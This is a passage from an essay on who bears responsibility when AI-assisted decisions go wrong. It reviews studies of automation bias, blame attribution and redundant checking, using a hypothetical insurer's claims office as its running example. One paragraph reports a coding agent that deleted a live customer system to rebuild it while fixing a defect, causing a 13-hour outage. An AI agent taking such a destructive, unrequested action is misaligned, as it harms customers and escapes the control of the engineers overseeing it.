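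Elish selected a few famous accidents and relied heavily on press coverage, so the paper doesn't show how often operators take too much of the blame. Calling blame misplaced also requires an independent view of who controlled what. That view is fairly easy to form for Three Mile Island, because investigators reconstructed what the operators could see.

### Someone chose the target

Other writers deny that learning machines leave a responsibility gap. Kiener argues that there is an abundance of responsibility. If a self-driving lorry kills a pedestrian, the engineers who wrote its software, the testers who looked for weaknesses, the regulators who approved it, the designers of the alerts and the person using it all played a part, and many of them had a duty to guard against such accidents. Those who had that duty are answerable by Kiener's test, whether or not they were careless.

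Kiener and Matthias agree that blame requires control, and disagree mainly about whether answerability does too. Matthias thinks it does. Kiener seems to be right about the claims case, because the manager could not have controlled what the system wrote about one woman, yet plainly owes her an account of why officers had 72 seconds to check it. But even if many people are answerable, we still don't know whom to punish, and a claimant who can question six people may get only a partial answer from each.

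*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) traces an AI system's apparent decisions back to choices that people made. Medsker and Virmani object to the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for a system that works without step-by-step instructions, while moral philosophers since Kant have used it for a being that can set its own moral principles. When a company attributes a failure to "autonomous behaviour", it implies the philosophers' meaning, and people may stop looking for whoever set up the system.

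People made equivalent choices at the insurer. They decided that short summaries were better than complete ones (the objective), that officers could reject a draft but not pause the system (the permissions), and that one officer could handle 400 drafts (the staffing). These people could have chosen differently, so they had more control than the officer did.

Medsker and Virmani describe a December 2025 incident in which Amazon engineers assigned the company's coding agent, Kiro, to fix a defect in a tool that customers use to track their costs. The agent deleted the live system to rebuild it, which caused a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon called this "user error" because an engineer's permissions were broader than they should have been. Medsker and Virmani reply that the engineer had no way to interrupt the agent and was a crumple zone.

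If permissions are human choices, then excessive permissions are a human error, which partly supports Amazon. But that doesn't settle whose error it was. Amazon required two people to approve such changes when engineers made them, but had never extended the rule to AI agents. Whoever was in charge of that rule seems at least as responsible as the engineer.

Moving responsibility upwards doesn't solve the problem of many hands, because several managers and two companies may have shaped the target. But it places it with people who have more time and more power to change things, and whose choices affect every file.

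### How "the system did it" protects people

The most serious objection to structural explanations is that they can excuse the people who built the structure. For example, a manager can agree that the system failed and commission a redesign without ever explaining why the target was 400.

The philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham call one form of this "agency laundering", in which someone hands a task to a technology or a process and then lets it shield them from accounting for the results. Air Canada tried a crude version when it told a tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected the argument in 2024, as Medsker and Virmani report.

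The writer Dan Davies calls a related arrangement an "accountability sink", in which a procedure determines the decision and nobody the victim can reach has the power to change it. Suppose the woman phones the insurer. The officer can't alter how the summaries work, the manager refers her to the developer, and the developer replies that the insurer chose the settings. Her complaint never reaches anyone who could act on it, and this can happen without anyone planning it.

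Thompson's best example is the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks. Its members deliberately avoided blaming individuals, and one of its chairs later said that naming "bad actors" would have blown the commission apart. In their report, they listed a "failure of imagination" among the main failures and wrote that "information was not shared", without identifying who failed to share it.

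Thompson argues that this made the report less useful for prevention as well as less fair. For example, Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism adviser, had less access to the president under George W. Bush than under Bill Clinton. To decide whether to redesign the job or appoint different people, one has to know who reduced that access, why, and what else they could have done. Likewise, a finding that the insurer's summaries were incomplete suggests fixing the summaries, while a finding that the manager saw the test result in March and renewed the exception in June suggests that someone else should have to approve exceptions.

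Blaming individuals can also protect powerful people. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, point to the notice under ChatGPT's text box that tells people to check important information. The notice makes users responsible for verification, although the product's confident tone discourages checking. Maitra and colleagues accept that lawyers who cite invented cases deserve their penalties, but they worry that public debate has limited room, so arguments about users crowd out arguments about companies. Kroll and colleagues similarly warn that relying on technical fixes can launder responsibility for safety to front-line developers and customers. They also note that the risks behind famous disasters were often well known beforehand, which is a good reason to doubt managers who say that nobody could have foreseen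 the problem.

So both kinds of explanation can be abused, and a good account names the decisions that mattered and who made them. Thompson would go further and appoint someone in advance to watch for structural defects and correct them. At the insurer, this might be one official who checks the omission rate every month and can lower the target. If the official ignores a bad figure, it will be clear whom to blame, however many people contributed to the refusals. Thompson admits the irony of solving the problem of many hands by involving one more person.

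### Honest error, risky habit and recklessness

Safety specialists in aviation and medicine have a more developed answer, which they call just culture. It keeps the system approach for most errors without excusing everyone. In the version by the American engineer and lawyer David Marx, an organisation supports people who make honest errors, coaches those who have slipped into risky habits, and disciplines those who consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Nothing in it limits these categories to junior staff:

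| | The claims officer | The manager |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Opens the letter and misreads the diagnosis | Bases the target on a trial that happened to include unusually simple claims |
| Risky habit | Stops opening attachments, as everyone else in the office has | Renews the exception for missing letters because nobody has complained |
| Recklessness | Approves 60 drafts in four minutes to leave early | Learns that missing letters are causing wrongful refusals and keeps the target to save money |

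This answers most of the objection about excuses, because a manager in the bottom row cannot blame the system. But AI-assisted work makes it harder to tell which row someone belongs in.

The main difficulty is that an impossible target makes a risky habit a job requirement. To meet the target, an officer must approve 320 of the 400 daily drafts unread. If 1% of drafts are wrong, the chance that at least one of those 320 is wrong is about 96% (1 − 0.99³²⁰). An officer who understands this knows that they will almost certainly approve a wrong decision each day. Every officer who does what the insurer asks therefore comes close to consciously disregarding a substantial risk.

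Recklessness requires an unjustifiable risk, and the same risk is harder for the manager to justify than for the officer. The manager's alternative is to spend more money, while the officer's is to miss the target and perhaps lose the job. But if the insurer has told staff that summaries omit scanned letters, an officer who approves a refusal for lack of a letter, without opening a scanned attachment one click away, is much harder to excuse. The same is true of the lawyers in *Lacey*, who resubmitted their brief after the special master's warning.

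Officers also leave more evidence than managers do. The software can record when an officer opened a file, how many seconds it stayed open, and whether they clicked on the attachment, but not whether they read it. There may be no record of why a manager chose a target of 400 instead of 200. An investigator applying the three categories fairly would therefore still find more evidence against officers, unless the insurer also requires managers to write down their reasons for each target.

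Sidney Dekker, a former airline pilot who studies safety, has argued that who draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour matters more than where they draw it. A manager who set the target and also classifies the officers' errors has an interest in attributing those errors to risky habits. Someone outside the claims department would be a better judge, and should probably look at the target first.

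### Whom people actually blame

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 people in total. Participants read about a two-member team, either two people or a person and an AI system, that processed bank loans. They then learned that the bank had found the team responsible for a mistake, but not which member had made it. Participants divided responsibility between the two members using sliders from 0 to 100. Some imagined being the employee, while others judged someone else.

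| The team's mistake | Whom participants judged | Human's share, with an AI teammate | Human's share, with a human teammate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending (study 1) | Themselves | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
| Falsified financial details (study 2) | Someone else | 65.6 | 51.4 | 14.2 |
| Wrong file numbers (study 2) | Someone else | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| Loans too large to repay (study 3) | Themselves | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
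| Discriminatory lending (study 4) | Someone else | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |
| Discriminatory lending (study 4) | Themselves | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |

The human's share of responsibility was higher with an AI teammate in every case, by about 7 to 14 points. (The paper also gives 64.6 for the falsified details, which would make that difference 13.2.) People assigned more responsibility to themselves as well as to others, which is surprising because people usually excuse themselves readily. In the first study, though, they still gave the AI system slightly more than half of the responsibility, so that result shows only that people blamed an AI teammate less than they would have blamed a human one.

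Nyilasy and colleagues think this is because people see an AI system as less free to choose. Participants did rate the human as more autonomous when the teammate was an AI system, and this statistically accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points of difference in the second study. But the researchers only measured these ratings and did not vary how autonomous the AI seemed, so the explanation is plausible but not yet well tested. They also did not preregister the studies, and every scenario was about bank loans.

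A survey of industrial workers appears to show the opposite. Human Resources Director's *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (2026) reports that TRADESAFE, a company that sells safety equipment, polled 514 American workers in September about a workplace safety procedure that contained a mistake. In a scenario where an AI system drafted the procedure, nobody reviewed it and someone was seriously injured, 56% blamed company leaders or the safety department, and only 9% blamed the employee who handled the document.

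*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports how people assigned blame for fatal crashes in cars that a human and a machine controlled together. When only one of them had made a mistake, people put more of the blame on that one, whether human or machine. When both had, they blamed the human more than the machine.

These results can be reconciled because the survey let people blame the organisation, while the experiments measured only how they divided the remaining blame. Suppose someone thinks that a bank deserves 60% of the blame for a bad loan, the loan officer 25% and the AI system 15%. Asked to name one culprit, that person would name the bank, as most of the workers in the survey did. Given a slider with only the officer and the AI system on it, the same person would give the officer 62.5 points (25 ÷ 40), which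 is close to what Nyilasy and colleagues found when participants judged someone else. If two human colleagues instead deserved 20% each, the person would set the slider at 50.

The stories also gave people different information. The workers knew that nobody had reviewed the draft, which implicates whoever should have arranged a review. The bank's audit blamed the team and did not cover workloads or rules. Factory and construction workers may also be quicker to think of management than people imagining a job in a bank. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving everyone the same story and letting half of them also assign points to managers and developers.

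In the survey, 39% of workers blamed leaders or the safety department when the AI draft had been reviewed, compared with 56% when it hadn't. If the groups were roughly equal in size, a gap this large is unlikely to be chance. The published account doesn't say how many workers blamed the reviewer, so we can't tell whether the blame moved to that person. But the result should still worry the claims officer, because it suggests that a company could attract less blame by adding a reviewer, even one who had no time to read anything.

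Reviewers may also accept more blame than their control over a decision warrants. For *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025) interviewed 40 staff at one NHS trust in England, including 28 clinicians. The clinicians felt ultimately liable for their patients' outcomes, including when they relied on AI systems whose reasoning they could not inspect.

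## Do care, training and accountability protect against AI errors?

The NHS clinicians felt liable for decisions they made with an AI system's help. If feeling liable makes people better at catching the system's errors, the case for blaming individuals is stronger, because those who miss an error could have caught it by taking their duty more seriously. Suppose the insurer puts a wrong draft in the queues of 200 officers, only 100 of whom it has trained and warned. If 90 of the trained officers catch it and only 40 of the others do, a trained officer who misses it probably did something unusual. If the numbers are 45 and 40, the training and warnings made little difference, and the misses are more likely due to conditions both groups share.

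Most of the recent experiments involve doctors and often report overall accuracy, which is a poor measure of whether people catch AI errors. Suppose a doctor working alone would get six of ten cases right. An AI system gets nine right, and its one error is on a case the doctor would get right alone. If the doctor accepts the system's answer on that case and on two of the four they would get wrong, they finish with seven right. Their accuracy has improved even though they missed the system's only error.

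### Telling doctors they are responsible

Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested whether doctors diagnose better when someone spells out who is responsible. They recruited 105 licensed hospital physicians, randomly assigned them to four groups, and excluded nine who failed attention checks, which left 24 in each group. Each doctor worked through ten written cases, five easy and five difficult, adapted from China's medical licensing examination. For each case, the doctor gave a diagnosis and a confidence rating, then saw ChatGPT's (GPT-5.2) diagnosis and reasoning. If the two diagnoses differed, the doctor could revise their own.

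The control group received no statement about responsibility. The other groups read one at the start and saw a matching prompt during the cases. One group read that the doctor was fully responsible, and another that responsibility was shared equally. In the "dynamic" group, the reminders appeared when the doctor and the AI disagreed.

| Group | Share of final diagnoses correct | Gap between confidence and accuracy (lower is better) |
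|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.592 | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 0.596 | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 0.496 | 0.383 |
| Prompts at disagreement | 0.717 | 0.040 |

Telling doctors that they were fully responsible made almost no difference to their accuracy. This is weak evidence against the idea that doctors miss things because they don't feel responsible enough. Doctors in the control group probably assumed they were responsible anyway, and nobody in a simulation faces a complaint or a lawsuit. The groups were also small, so the true effect could be anything from a loss of 9 percentage points to a gain of nearly 10. Liu and Wu think the result contradicts the "captain of the ship" doctrine, which makes the physician answerable for everything. But the doctrine is about liability, and it could be fair even if it prevented no errors.

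The prompts at moments of disagreement did much better, improving results by 12.5 points over the control group (plausible range 4.3 to 20.7). Liu and Wu suggest that a reminder during a disagreement makes doctors verify the diagnosis, while doctors who share responsibility equally may leave some of the thinking to the AI. They did not measure how responsible anyone felt, and they call this second effect, diffusion of responsibility, plausible but unproven.

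A rival explanation is that the prompts simply got doctors to accept more good advice. Doctors in the dynamic group did agree with the AI and change their diagnoses more often than those in the control and full-responsibility groups. The advice was probably good. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5, an earlier model, answered about 93% of 2,207 multiple-choice dermatology questions correctly on its own. If GPT-5.2 did as well on Liu and Wu's cases, a doctor who copied every answer would have scored about 20 points higher than the best group. The smaller gap between confidence and accuracy also fits this explanation. If the gaps consist of overconfidence, average confidence was similar in the control group (0.742) and the dynamic group (0.757), so the gap was smaller because accuracy was higher.

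The rival explanation does not easily explain the equal-responsibility group's results. Those doctors also agreed with the AI and revised their diagnoses more often, at rates not significantly different from the dynamic group's, yet they had the lowest accuracy of all. Accepting more of the same good advice should have helped both groups. Liu and Wu's explanation does not easily fit these results either, because a doctor who defers to a system that is usually right should be more accurate. Perhaps GPT-5.2 was wrong more often than its reputation suggests, and the dynamic group was better at telling when. Or perhaps the equal group happened to include slightly weaker doctors.

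With 24 doctors in each group, chance is a serious possibility. Out of 240 diagnoses per group, the dynamic group's advantage over the controls was 30 diagnoses, and the equal group's deficit was 23. The advantage remains statistically significant after correcting for comparisons among the four groups, but the deficit could easily be due to chance (P = 0.07). No group received an equally prominent prompt that left out responsibility, so a simple reminder to look again might have worked just as well.

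The experiment is fairly good evidence that a well-timed prompt can improve diagnosis, but weak evidence that such a prompt helps doctors catch AI errors, because Liu and Wu did not report separate results for the cases where the AI was wrong. A larger trial could include wrong AI advice in three of the ten cases and compare the groups' diagnoses in those three.

### Answering for accuracy

Psychologists who studied automation in aviation looked directly at machine errors. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) tested whether social accountability, meaning that people expect to justify themselves to someone, reduced automation bias in two groups of participants. They reported a benefit among those who saw themselves as accountable. In a follow-up experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 2000, students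 who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias. Wilkins cites this experiment in a thesis on accountability and automation as evidence that accountability improves performance.

This is some of the best evidence for the individual view, because people made fewer errors when they expected to answer for them, even though the machine and the task stayed the same. It also shows that what people answer for matters. An insurer that grades its officers on clearing 400 drafts a day holds them accountable for speed, so it has no reason to expect fewer errors.

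The results were weaker with professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which they could follow wrong automated cues or miss problems the automation did not flag. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect. But the pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only when they went back over the data, and conscientious pilots may simply be more likely to say they feel accountable. If the pattern is real, it supports the individual view in one respect, since some pilots in the same cockpit checked more than others. The results are less encouraging for managers who hope to increase checking by telling staff they are accountable.

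Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested money and feedback as protections against AI errors. Across three experiments, 1,372 people solved puzzles in which the obvious answer is usually wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and others wrongly. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without the chatbot when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with hardly any scrutiny. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it had led them to a wrong answer.

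The third experiment had 450 participants. Half of them could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Shaw and Nave report that incentives and feedback improved performance and may partly reduce cognitive surrender, but a faulty chatbot still lowered accuracy. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) similarly reports that wrong advice made people less willing to admit ignorance, even when they had an incentive to be accurate.

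If 20 cents and feedback can prevent some errors, then the people who made those errors could have avoided them with more effort, which supports the individual view. But participants received the money and the feedback together, so we can't tell which helped. The feedback may well have helped more, because it told people that the chatbot had just misled them. The claims officer never sees the appeals, so gets no such warning. An insurer that wanted the same benefit would have to send officers the results of their own decisions.

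### What training leaves untouched

The clearest test of trained people is a 2025 study from Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Researchers recruited 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

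Doctors with the unaltered recommendations named the correct diagnosis as their first choice in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given the flawed set. On a broader score for diagnostic reasoning, the averages were 84.9% and 73.3%. These figures cover all six cases, but the flawed set contained errors in only three. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the doctors given the flawed set were right in about 62% of the cases with errors, roughly 29 points below the other group. Twenty hours of training had not fully protected them from the flawed advice.

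The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. Untrained doctors might also have scored 62% on the flawed cases, or they might have scored 40%. Trained doctors still had room to improve. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, doctors who saw accuracy cues beside the advice scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the advice alone.

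Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared different kinds of instruction in an earlier experiment. Training that focused on automation bias reduced commission errors (following wrong advice) but not omission errors (missing what the machine didn't flag). This makes sense, because someone who has learned to distrust advice can check each piece as it arrives, but nothing prompts them to check when the machine gives no advice. The insurer's officers might therefore learn to question refusals and still pay a fraudulent claim that the system hadn't flagged.

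### Doctors who read the sources

Chanda and colleagues' main experiment is particularly useful because every doctor in it had to check the evidence. The researchers built CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions and shows the guideline and textbook passages it relied on. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries first answered 16 questions each on their own. They then saw CORA's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and kept or changed their own.

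Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. In 48 decisions the doctor had started out right and CORA was wrong, and how those went depended heavily on the sources:

- When the doctor judged that none of the sources supported CORA's answer, they kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 decisions (92%).
- When the doctor judged that at least one source did, they kept it in only 8 of 23 (34.8%).

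A wrong answer can't have had real support, so the doctors in the second group had read a source and found support that wasn't there. Chanda and colleagues point out that a source can be about the right disease and the right drug without establishing the answer. A careful claims officer could make the same mistake. Suppose the draft refusing the woman's payments links to a note from her family doctor that reads "awaiting specialist assessment". The officer opens the note, finds those words, and approves the refusal with more confidence than before, without having read the specialist's letter on page 31, which was written six weeks after the note.

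Chanda and colleagues describe these numbers as imprecise, because they rest on 48 decisions, and observational, because nobody assigned the misleading sources at random. The doctors also rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, so a doctor who was already wavering may have rated them more generously. Some questions may also have been harder, with sources that would have confused anyone. But the result shows that looking at the evidence doesn't guarantee protection against AI errors, even for specialists who have been told to judge it.

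### How rare is harmful adoption?

Some studies of pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, seem much more reassuring. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists each examined 658 cases both with and without an AI system, four weeks apart. Their accuracy was 83.2% without the system and 91.7% with it. Pathologists who had been right without the system adopted its wrong answer in only 12 of 5,264 assisted readings (0.2%).

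Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, found a higher rate. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate beside each image. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. In 38 of 560 assisted readings (about 7%), an expert who had been right alone followed the system to a wrong answer.

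These figures count every reading, including the great majority in which the system was right and could not have misled anyone. They therefore make it look rare for an expert to give up a right answer for a wrong one, and someone who blames the individual could fairly use them to argue that an expert who does so has something to explain. Guo and colleagues' system was wrong in just 120 of the 5,264 readings. In 93 of those, the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the system's error, and in 81 of the 93 the pathologist had also been wrong without the system. That leaves at most 39 readings in which the pathologist had been right alone and the system was wrong. Pathologists gave up the right answer in 12 of these, or at least 31%.

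| Study | Right answers lost when the AI was wrong, as a share of all decisions | As a share of decisions where the expert was right alone and the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues | 17 of 736 (2.3%) | 17 of 48 (35%) |
| Guo and colleagues | 12 of 5,264 (0.2%) | 12 of at most 39 (at least 31%) |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 38 of 560 (6.8%) | Not reported |

By the second measure, the dermatologists and the lung pathologists look rather similar. Guo and colleagues' rate of harm was so low mainly because their system was rarely wrong, so we can learn little from it about whether the pathologists could protect themselves from the system's errors. Some of the 12 reversals may also have had nothing to do with the AI, since a pathologist may read the same slide differently the second time. In another 20 readings, a pathologist did worse with the system without having adopted an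 error from it.

The 81 readings also matter for blame. When the system was wrong, the pathologist had usually been wrong without it, presumably because the same slides were difficult for both. In such a case, the pathologist would probably have made the same mistake alone, but an investigator who later saw that they had agreed with a faulty system might blame automation bias.

Evidence from ordinary practice is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics. Researchers tested whether a classifier could distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who didn't. It did little better than chance, which is good evidence that the physicians weren't simply copying the chatbot. But the test looked for copying in general, so it could have missed a few cases of harmful copying.

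Rosbach and colleagues also gave the experts a ten-second countdown for half of the images. Harmful reversals were equally frequent with and without the countdown, at 19 in 280 readings in each condition, but the countdown seemed to make them worse. The average error in those readings was about 19 percentage points without the countdown and 28 with it. With so few reversals, this is only a hint, and a countdown on a screen is different from a long queue of patients.

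### Differences between people, and the single case

In several of these studies, some people resisted wrong advice much better than others. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the experiment with the largest difference, in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% correctly when it was right and 45.5% when it was wrong.

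Experience therefore protected radiologists substantially, but even the most experienced group erred more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. A hospital could sensibly assign its most experienced radiologists to the riskiest images, but it would find it harder to justify calling one of them careless for an error that most equally experienced colleagues would also have made. Rosbach and colleagues likewise found that more experienced experts relied less on the AI, though the difference was modest. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), experts with over 15 years' experience scored about 0.18 lower than those with under five.

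Shaw and Nave found that people were more likely to surrender to the chatbot if they trusted AI more, enjoyed effortful thinking less, or scored lower on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Nobody is negligent for having less fluid intelligence, but avoiding effort is closer to carelessness. Trust may depend on how the employer introduced the system and how often it has been right. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) list user traits such as expertise among the factors in overreliance, along with features of the model and the interface. They also note that people who rely too much on AI typically don't intend to.

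An average also doesn't show how errors are spread among people. Imagine two hospitals, each with 100 doctors who receive ten wrong suggestions each and together follow 35% of them. In one hospital, every doctor follows three or four. In the other, 35 doctors follow all ten and the rest follow none. Carelessness is a weak explanation when errors are spread evenly, as with the insurer's wrongful refusals. Chanda and colleagues' 48 decisions came from 46 doctors, or about one each, so they don't show which pattern is closer to reality.

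The average also combines situations that an investigator should separate. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors gave up a right answer in 35% of the decisions where CORA was wrong. By that average, a doctor who did so would seem to fail the substitution test, because most peers kept the right answer. But of the 23 doctors who thought a source supported the wrong answer, 15 switched to it, so any of those 15 would pass if compared with peers in the same situation. Only 2 of the 25 who saw no support switched, and they would have more to explain.

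Even then, the numbers only indicate what peers would probably have done, and the facts of the case can support the opposite conclusion. One of the 15 would be hard to excuse if a colleague had warned them that morning that CORA was misreading its sources, while one of the two might be excusable if they had been called away to an emergency halfway through the question.

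## Does a second checker make the decision safer?

If trained and careful people still miss many of an AI system's errors, the insurer could pay a second officer to check every refusal again. Suppose each officer misses 20% of the wrong refusals. If their misses are unrelated, the second officer misses 20% of the ones the first missed, so together they miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). Training and accountability are rarely expected to reduce misses that much, which helps explain why hospitals often have two radiologists read the same mammogram.

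The second 0.2 in the calculation is the second officer's miss rate on errors that the first has already missed, and that rate can be much higher than 20%. If the second officer misses half of these errors, the pair misses 10% of all errors. If the second officer misses all of them, the pair misses 20%, the same as the first officer alone, and the insurer is paying a second salary without catching any more errors.

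The rate could rise if the second officer makes less effort, knowing that a colleague has already looked, or if both officers rely on the same misleading evidence, such as the summary that omits the letter. In the second case, extra effort makes little difference. Both problems can also arise with a single officer, because a person who checks an AI system's work is already a second checker.

### Counting the same evidence twice

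People can easily mistake two opinions based on the same evidence for two separate pieces of evidence. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect, and Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) study it in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. In one of their examples, one patient in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. If only the doctor assesses a patient and flags them, the patient has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If the AI system flags the patient too, using different evidence, the chance rises to 83.1%.

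If the AI system reads the same X-ray as the doctor and always reaches the same result, its flag adds no information, and the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who treats the two results as independent will be 83% sure, and may start a treatment that 14 out of 15 such patients don't need.

Amin and colleagues also work out when a person who makes this mistake would be better off without the AI system. In their model, the person and the system each form an estimate by averaging facts from a common pool. The person knows how accurate the system is but treats all its facts as new.

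Suppose a claims officer is estimating how many hours a day a claimant can work. The officer has read ten equally informative documents and has general experience worth another two. The AI system bases its estimate on four documents, three of which the officer has already read. By the model's formula, seeing that estimate raises the officer's average squared error by about 3%, because the harm from counting three documents twice outweighs the benefit of one new document. If the system uses eight documents and the officer has read six of them, the error falls by 4%. If it uses 12 and the officer has read nine, the error falls by 12.5%, but using the system's estimate alone would reduce it slightly more.

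More generally, the advice always helps if the officer already has less than half of the system's facts. If the officer has more than half, the advice helps only if the system is good enough to outweigh the harm from counting the shared facts twice. An officer who allowed for the overlap correctly would never do worse with the advice than without it.

This is a model, not an experiment, and nobody has measured the overlap in a claims office. But it describes how a conscientious person could get worse at the job while trying just as hard. The officer can't correct for the overlap unless the draft shows which documents it was based on, and the insurer and the developer decide whether it shows them.

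### Checking after a robot

*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested whether people make less effort when a machine has checked first. The equivalent in human groups is social loafing, or working less hard on a shared task than one would alone. Forty-two students looked for cracks, scratches and soldering faults in 320 images of circuit boards. Some worked alone, while others received boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected, with the defects marked in red. The robot marked every defect in the first three-quarters of the images but missed five of the last 24 defects, so it caught 94.8% overall.

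The images were blurred except for a small window that the students moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board the students uncovered and for how long. Both groups uncovered about 90% of the image area and spent nearly the same time doing so. Both also said they had worked hard and felt responsible for the task. But the students who checked after the robot found, on average, 3.3 of the five defects it had missed, while those working alone found 4.2 of the same five.

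The pair was still much safer than either the robot or a student alone. Out of 1,000 defects, the robot would miss 52. A person as alert as the students working alone would miss about 15% of those 52, or eight. The students who followed the robot missed 34%, or 18. The pair would miss about 1.8% of all defects. That is roughly twice the 0.8% expected if their errors were independent, but far less than the robot's 5.2% or the 20% that students missed on their own.

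Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students kept up the routine of searching but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, a supervisor would struggle to detect the problem, because the mouse records would show a thorough search.

I would be cautious about calling this loafing, though.

The students who worked alone came across a defect in about one in four images. Those who followed the robot had gone through 240 images without finding a defect that it had missed. People who rarely find anything tend to search less well, as Wolfe's experiment with cluttered pictures showed. The rarity of missed defects could therefore have produced the same result even if the students never thought of the robot as a partner. The groups were also small, and the difference in defects found is statistically significant only on a one-sided test.

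### Hiding the first checker's answer

The robot's marks showed the students what it had found. An organisation can instead hide the first checker's results from the second, which researchers call blinding. Cymek (2024) tested both arrangements with human pairs in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*. Under mild time pressure, participants searched 320 simulated mammograms for a rare letter E, hidden in visual noise alongside similar-looking Fs.

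In the blinded experiment, neither inspector saw the other's marks. In the nonblinded experiment, second inspectors saw marks that they believed came from their partner. The marks were scripted to be perfect for the first 240 images and then stop, which left nine targets unmarked in the last 80.

| | Targets found by one person working alone | Targets found by a pair | What the pair would find if its members' misses were unrelated |
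|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded, all images | 40% | 71% | 73% |
| Nonblinded, last 80 images | 36% | 67% | 63% |

The last column uses the detection rates of the pairs' own members. In both experiments, adding a second checker improved detection nearly as much as it would if the two members' misses were independent. But pairs also raised more false alarms than people working alone.

Seeing the marks did change how people worked. Second inspectors spent about 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors, who knew that someone would see their marks. But people working alone spent 7.6 seconds, not significantly different from the second inspectors' time, so Cymek did not find loafing in the strict sense. These results also fit the rarity explanation for the circuit boards, because everyone here, including the people working alone, was looking for something rare.

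Earlier experiments found more loafing when people had other work to do. Cymek describes a simulated chemical plant in which participants handled three tasks at once. Second checkers who saw the ratings of a highly reliable colleague checked much less than people working alone, while those who couldn't see any ratings did not cut back. In another study, two people monitoring the same automated system did not check significantly more in total than one person alone.

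A claims officer with 400 drafts to clear probably works in conditions closer to those of the busy chemical plant than the quiet laboratory, so the insurer would be wise to hide the first officer's verdict from the second. But if both officers read the same summary, they would still be relying on the same evidence.

### Panels of AI judges

The insurer might prefer more AI systems as checkers, since they don't get bored. Many developers already have several models vote on whether an answer is right. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much such a panel adds. Nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer.

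The models tended to be wrong about the same pairs, with an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r),

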